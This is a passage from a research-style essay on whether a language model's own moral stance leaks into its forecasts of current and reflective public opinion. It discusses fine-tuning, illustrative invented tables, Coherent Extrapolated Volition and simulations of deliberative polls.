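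Still, nobody measured the models' own stances before or after training. The researchers trained base models because earlier work had found them better at predicting surveys. An assistant with a definite stance might respond differently to this training. The training also changes the next-word probabilities that a model uses to give its own answers, so it could change the model's stance along with its forecasts.

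A more direct method would train the model to separate its predictions from its stance. Researchers could pair each survey question with several stances, inserted in the prompt or produced by adapters, and train the model to give the same, correct percentages every time. This would train the model to ignore its stance when predicting, as well as to learn the poll results. The proposal is untested, and the model might learn to ignore only the kinds of stance used in training.

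### What success would require

A technique has separated a model's stance from its forecasts if the forecasts become more accurate and no longer change with the stance. Suppose 45% of the public supports a policy, and researchers obtain forecasts of that figure from the same model with a stance in favour and with a stance against. The table shows invented results for three techniques.

| Technique | Forecast, stance in favour | Forecast, stance against | Average error | Movement |
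|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 10 points |
| A | 50% | 40% | 5 points | 10 points |
| B | 55% | 55% | 10 points | 0 points |
| C | 46% | 46% | 1 point | 0 points |

Technique A halves the error by correcting a general tendency to guess too high, but the model's stance influences its forecasts as much as before. Technique B removes that influence but is no more accurate, as would happen if the model had learned to answer 55% to every question. Only technique C both reduces the error and removes the influence. The comparison is fair only if the model's stance differs by the same amount in every row, because a prompt that weakened the stance would make the forecasts move less without separating them from it. Carry-over corrects for differences in how much the stance moves. Forecasts should also still vary between groups that really differ, which SubPOP's education test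 checks.

None of the studies tested both conditions on forecasts of real people's opinions.

| Study | Compared predictions with real opinion | Changed the model's stance |
|---|---|---|
| Wedgwood and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | No |
| *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* | Yes | No |
| Choi and colleagues, second study | No | Yes, by inserting a choice |
| Pradhan and colleagues | No | Yes, by activation steering |
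| Dierking and colleagues | No | Yes, by training |

Dierking and colleagues came closest. They changed the models' preferences and tested the models on questions with a right answer, but that answer came from dataset labels rather than a survey. They also did not change the preferences again after the extra training, so it is unknown whether the retrained models would have kept their own stance separate from their predictions under a new stance. Of the techniques here, survey fine-tuning has the strongest accuracy results. Testing it on the second condition would mean giving the fine-tuned model opposing stances and asking for the same forecasts again.

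## Predictions of what people would think on reflection

Some proposals for guiding powerful AI systems require predicting people's *considered judgements*, the views they would hold if they knew more and had thought harder. For instance, a government consulting an AI system about factory farming might want to know how many people would support a ban after careful reflection, as well as how many support one today.

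The best-known version comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which proposed it as the goal for a future superintelligence. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In a clear sense, Fred wants box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky extends this from one missing fact to everything that might change people's minds. The AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", had become the people we wish we were and had matured together. It would act where those wishes largely agreed. Where it could not predict the outcome of reflection, it would leave the options open rather than guess.

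Projection would undermine this plan. A model that cannot predict what people would conclude might report its own conclusion instead, hiding the uncertainty that should have kept the options open. Yudkowsky also holds that an AI's programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, but whoever trained the model's stance gets a larger vote if that stance influences the forecast.

### How much carry-over reflection could justify

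No survey records what people would think after ideal reflection, so nobody can calculate the error in a forecast of it. Nor can anyone calculate the regression weight g, which requires a true figure for each question. Researchers can still change a model's stance and check whether its forecast changes, so such tests matter more here than they do for present opinion.

When a model's own view changes, a shift in its prediction of what people would think on reflection is harder to interpret than a shift in its prediction of what they think now. If the model has polling data on a ban, a change in its own view of the ban is almost no reason to change its estimate of current support. But it may be a good reason to change its forecast of support after reflection, if people who reflect tend to reach the right answer.

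Suppose a model assumes that a person would support the ban on reflection with probability 0.8 if a ban is right, and with probability 0.3 if it is wrong. If c is the model's confidence that a ban is right, it should forecast

considered support = 0.8 × c + 0.3 × (1 − c)

With a confidence of 0.4, the forecast is 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.50. With a confidence of 0.9, it is 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75. The stance has moved by 50 points and the forecast by 25, so the carry-over is 50%. This is a calculation from assumed probabilities, and no experiment has measured them. In general,

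justified carry-over = probability of support if right − probability of support if wrong

The table applies this to four views about what reflection does.

| What reflection does | Support if right | Support if wrong | Forecast, confidence 0.4 → 0.9 | Justified carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always finds the right answer | 0.95 | 0.05 | 41% → 86% | 90% |
| Often finds it | 0.80 | 0.30 | 50% → 75% | 50% |
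| Leaves people divided, whatever is right | 0.45 | 0.45 | 45% → 45% | 0% |
| Brings most people to support a ban, whatever is right | 0.90 | 0.90 | 90% → 90% | 0% |

In the last row, people agree almost completely, but the model's view of what is right still doesn't help it predict what they would think. Agreement therefore doesn't justify carry-over unless reflection also tends to lead people to the right answer.

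Some philosophers hold that what is valuable for a person is what an idealized version of that person would value. On that view, the two probabilities for an idealized person are 1 and 0 by definition, so the justified carry-over is 100%. But a model would first have to work out what the idealized person would conclude, then adopt that conclusion as its own view of what is valuable for the person. Training that changed the model's view directly would only make both that view and its prediction wrong.

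### Whether reflection finds the right answer

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argued that claims about what people have reason to do can be true only if all fully rational people would come to want the same things, and that we can have some confidence that they would. His evidence was partly historical. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, a paper that examines his argument, describes it as an induction: moral argument has tended to produce agreement in the past, so today's disputes should also dissolve among fully rational people.

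If Smith was right, the two probabilities would be close to 1 and 0 for fully rational people. They would be closer together for real people who had spent a month reading about farming, and the justified carry-over would be smaller.

Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, argued that Smith had not adequately justified either claim. *Converging on values* (1999) also gives reasons to doubt that people would all have the same desires if their beliefs were corrected and they deliberated rationally. Smith has since changed position on a closely related question, which is whether and how reasoning can be used to criticize the things people want for their own sake. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024), Smith rejects the book's answer and offers a different one.

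The historical argument is also weaker than the calculation requires. People may have come to agree because of new laws, greater wealth or pressure to conform. If those causes would have produced agreement on a wrong answer just as easily, past agreement is no evidence that reflection leads people to the right one.

Writers on AI also have doubts about extrapolation. Yudkowsky thinks it "quite unlikely" that everyone would discover a single moral theory, and allows that different ways of defining the extrapolation might lead to different end points. *Positive Alignment* (2026), on designing AI to help people flourish, does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent end point. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the whole framing. It discusses a story in which religious fundamentalists and an atheist discover that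 they share one extrapolated volition, and says that alignment research usually assumes this without stating it. *Position* (2026) accepts an idealized target but objects that Yudkowsky's version requires solving the entire problem of extrapolation first.

The conclusions people reach on reflection may also depend on where they start. Someone who visits a slaughterhouse before talking to farmers might reach a different conclusion from someone who talks to the farmers first, even if both eventually learn the same facts. There would then be no single considered judgement to predict, so a good forecast would give a range and depend on people's present views and how they reflected. The model's own view would justify almost no change to the forecast, because it adds only one more respondent.

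A model can forecast what people would think on reflection without settling whether reflection often finds the right answer. Suppose that if it does, the model would be justified in carrying over 50% of its own stance into the forecast. If the model gives that view a 30% chance, and gives a 70% chance to views on which what is right makes no difference and no carry-over is justified, the overall carry-over should be 0.3 × 50%, or 15%.

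### When the confidence comes from arbitrary training

In an experiment, the model's confidence rises from 0.4 to 0.9 because a researcher has trained an adapter or added a steering vector. The researcher could just as easily have lowered it to 0.1, so the change is no evidence about factory farming. Even someone certain that reflection finds the right answer should not want the forecast to change with the model's confidence. Anyone who knew about the intervention would keep using 0.4 and forecast 50%.

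However, the model may have no way to detect that the new confidence is artificial, since its activations need not contain any sign of this. Given a confidence of 0.9, 75% is the forecast that fits its other assumptions. The model could therefore reason soundly and still produce a worthless forecast.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models readily accept a planted view as their own. Six models played South Korean citizens deciding whether their country should finish building two nuclear reactors. Each simulated citizen received an argument against the side it had taken, and the researchers varied only the label giving the argument's source. With GPT-6 Sol, 18% of the citizens switched sides when the argument was labelled as another participant's, 34% when it was labelled as an expert's, 75% when it had no label, and 93% when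 it was labelled as the citizen's own previous turn, although the citizen had never made it. Across the six models, this last figure ranged from 81% to 93%.

The label was in the prompt, so the result may not extend to stances produced by training or steering. The models may also have read the label as an instruction to be consistent, and Jang and colleagues do not establish whether this explains the result. Still, the result gives little reason to expect a model to notice that a view came from somewhere else.

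A researcher could test this by telling the model that training had altered its view of factory farming, then asking for the forecast again. If the forecast returned from 75% to about 50%, the model could at least discount a stance once it knew the source. The same question arises for models in ordinary use, because their views on moral questions depend partly on a company's training choices.

### A paired test

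These arguments imply different standards for forecasts of current opinion and forecasts of opinion after reflection, so a study could ask for both. The researcher changes the model's stance on a ban, with a neutral copy as the control, as in the before-and-after design. The model then estimates how many adults support a ban now and how many would after careful reflection. The researcher should measure stance as the model's stated probability that a ban is right, because the calculation depends on confidence.

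The table shows invented results for three models, after subtracting any movement in the neutral copy. Confidence rises from 0.4 to 0.9 in each.

| Model | Present support | Considered support | Carry-over, present | Carry-over, considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% → 30% | 50% → 50% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 30% → 30% | 50% → 75% | 0% | 50% |
| C | 30% → 45% | 50% → 65% | 30% | 30% |

Model A's stance affects neither its estimate of present support nor its prediction of support on reflection. Model C's stance affects both equally. A belief in moral convergence cannot explain why Model C's estimate of present support rose. The likelier causes are projection of its own stance onto other people and a general tendency to attach higher numbers to a ban. Model B shows the pattern we would expect if it assumed that people often reach the right answer on reflection.

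Another possible explanation for model B's result is that its second forecast was easier to shift, because polls measure present support but nothing measures considered support. To check, the researcher could ask for a third forecast that is just as uncertain but unrelated to what is right, such as support for a ban after a year of heavy advertising by meat producers. If that forecast also rose by 25 points, an assumption about reflection would be a poor explanation for the result.

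The researcher could also ask the model for the two probabilities behind the calculation: how likely people would be, on reflection, to support a ban if it is right, and if it is wrong. Answers of 0.8 and 0.3 would account for all 25 points. Answers of 0.5 and 0.4 would justify a carry-over of only 10%, or 5 points, and leave 20 points unexplained. The researcher should ask for both probabilities before and after the model's stance changes, because training might alter them too.

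Even if a model passed these checks, its forecast would be based on a confidence that the researcher installed. The paired test can show whether the movement fits the model's assumptions about reflection, but the installed stance would still not be evidence about morality. Someone who wants a usable forecast should therefore still prefer model A's result to model B's.

### Deliberative polls as a partial check

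In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of the public answers a survey, studies balanced material, discusses the issue and answers the survey again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), it aims to reveal what the public would think given the time and resources to consider an issue more deeply. Researchers can compare a forecast of those considered views with the results of the second survey.

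*Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses three large deliberative polls. A few days of discussion fall far short of ideal reflection, but the results give some support to both sides of the argument about convergence. Many participants changed places relative to one another, and in one of the polls disagreement grew on 9% of the items. The support that people expressed during a discussion strongly predicted how opinions changed, especially when speakers justified their views well. Changes of opinion therefore seem to depend both on good reasons and on who happens to be in the discussion.

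Researchers have compared language models with deliberative polls mainly by having the models play the participants. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) used America in One Room, a 2019 poll of 526 American voters. They gave models the participants' demographic details and asked the same questions before and after a balanced briefing. On five statements about supporters of the opposing party, the real participants became less hostile by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Personas played by Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B also became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much. DeepSeek V3's personas hardly changed, and GPT-5.1's became more hostile by 0.50 points.

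Wali and Tayyab also replaced the political briefing with articles about pasta, gardening and chess. After reading these, the personas of GPT-5.1 and Gemini became 0.75 points less hostile, more than three times the human change. Compared with that control, the political briefing made Gemini's personas 0.61 points less hostile and GPT-5.1's 1.25 points more hostile. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the people joined moderated discussions and heard from competing experts, while the personas only read.

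Jang and colleagues simulated South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll on whether to resume building two reactors. They built 498 simulated citizens from real respondents' records, gave them summaries of both sides' arguments and had them discuss the issue in groups of six. Before the real event, 57.0% of panel members who took a side wanted to resume construction, and at the end 59.2% did. The simulated citizens' initial support ranged from 29% with DeepSeek V4.1 to 89% with Qwen 3.8 Flash, but with all six models, a majority favoured halting construction at the end.

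When asked directly, without a persona, all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction. This was recall of a published result, so it does not show that the models can forecast considered opinion. But a model's personas can fail to reproduce an outcome that the model itself can recall.

The discussions may have drifted towards the models' own stances. Jang and colleagues cite earlier research that found such a drift, but their own results on other policy questions only partly fit it. With no persona, GPT-6 Sol almost never prioritised adapting to climate change over switching to renewable energy, but groups of its personas that began evenly split ended almost unanimously for adaptation. On which climate technology to support, the groups also ended up opposing the model's own answer. Both times, they moved towards the side that most of the personas overall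 had chosen before any discussion. How a model plays its personas can evidently affect the outcome more than the stance it takes without one.

A direct test would use deliberative polls held after a model's training data ends. The researcher would give the model the first survey's results and a description of the event, then ask it to forecast the second survey under opposing stances. This would measure accuracy and carry-over. The forecasts should also be more accurate than a guess that nothing will change. In the South Korean poll, that guess would have missed by only 2.2 points, so a useful test needs many questions on which opinion really changed.

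The forecast must also specify how to count undecided people. The undecided share of the South Korean panel fell from 35.8% at the start to 3.3% at the end. Support for resuming construction therefore rose from about 37% to 57% of the whole panel, but barely changed as a share of those who took a side.
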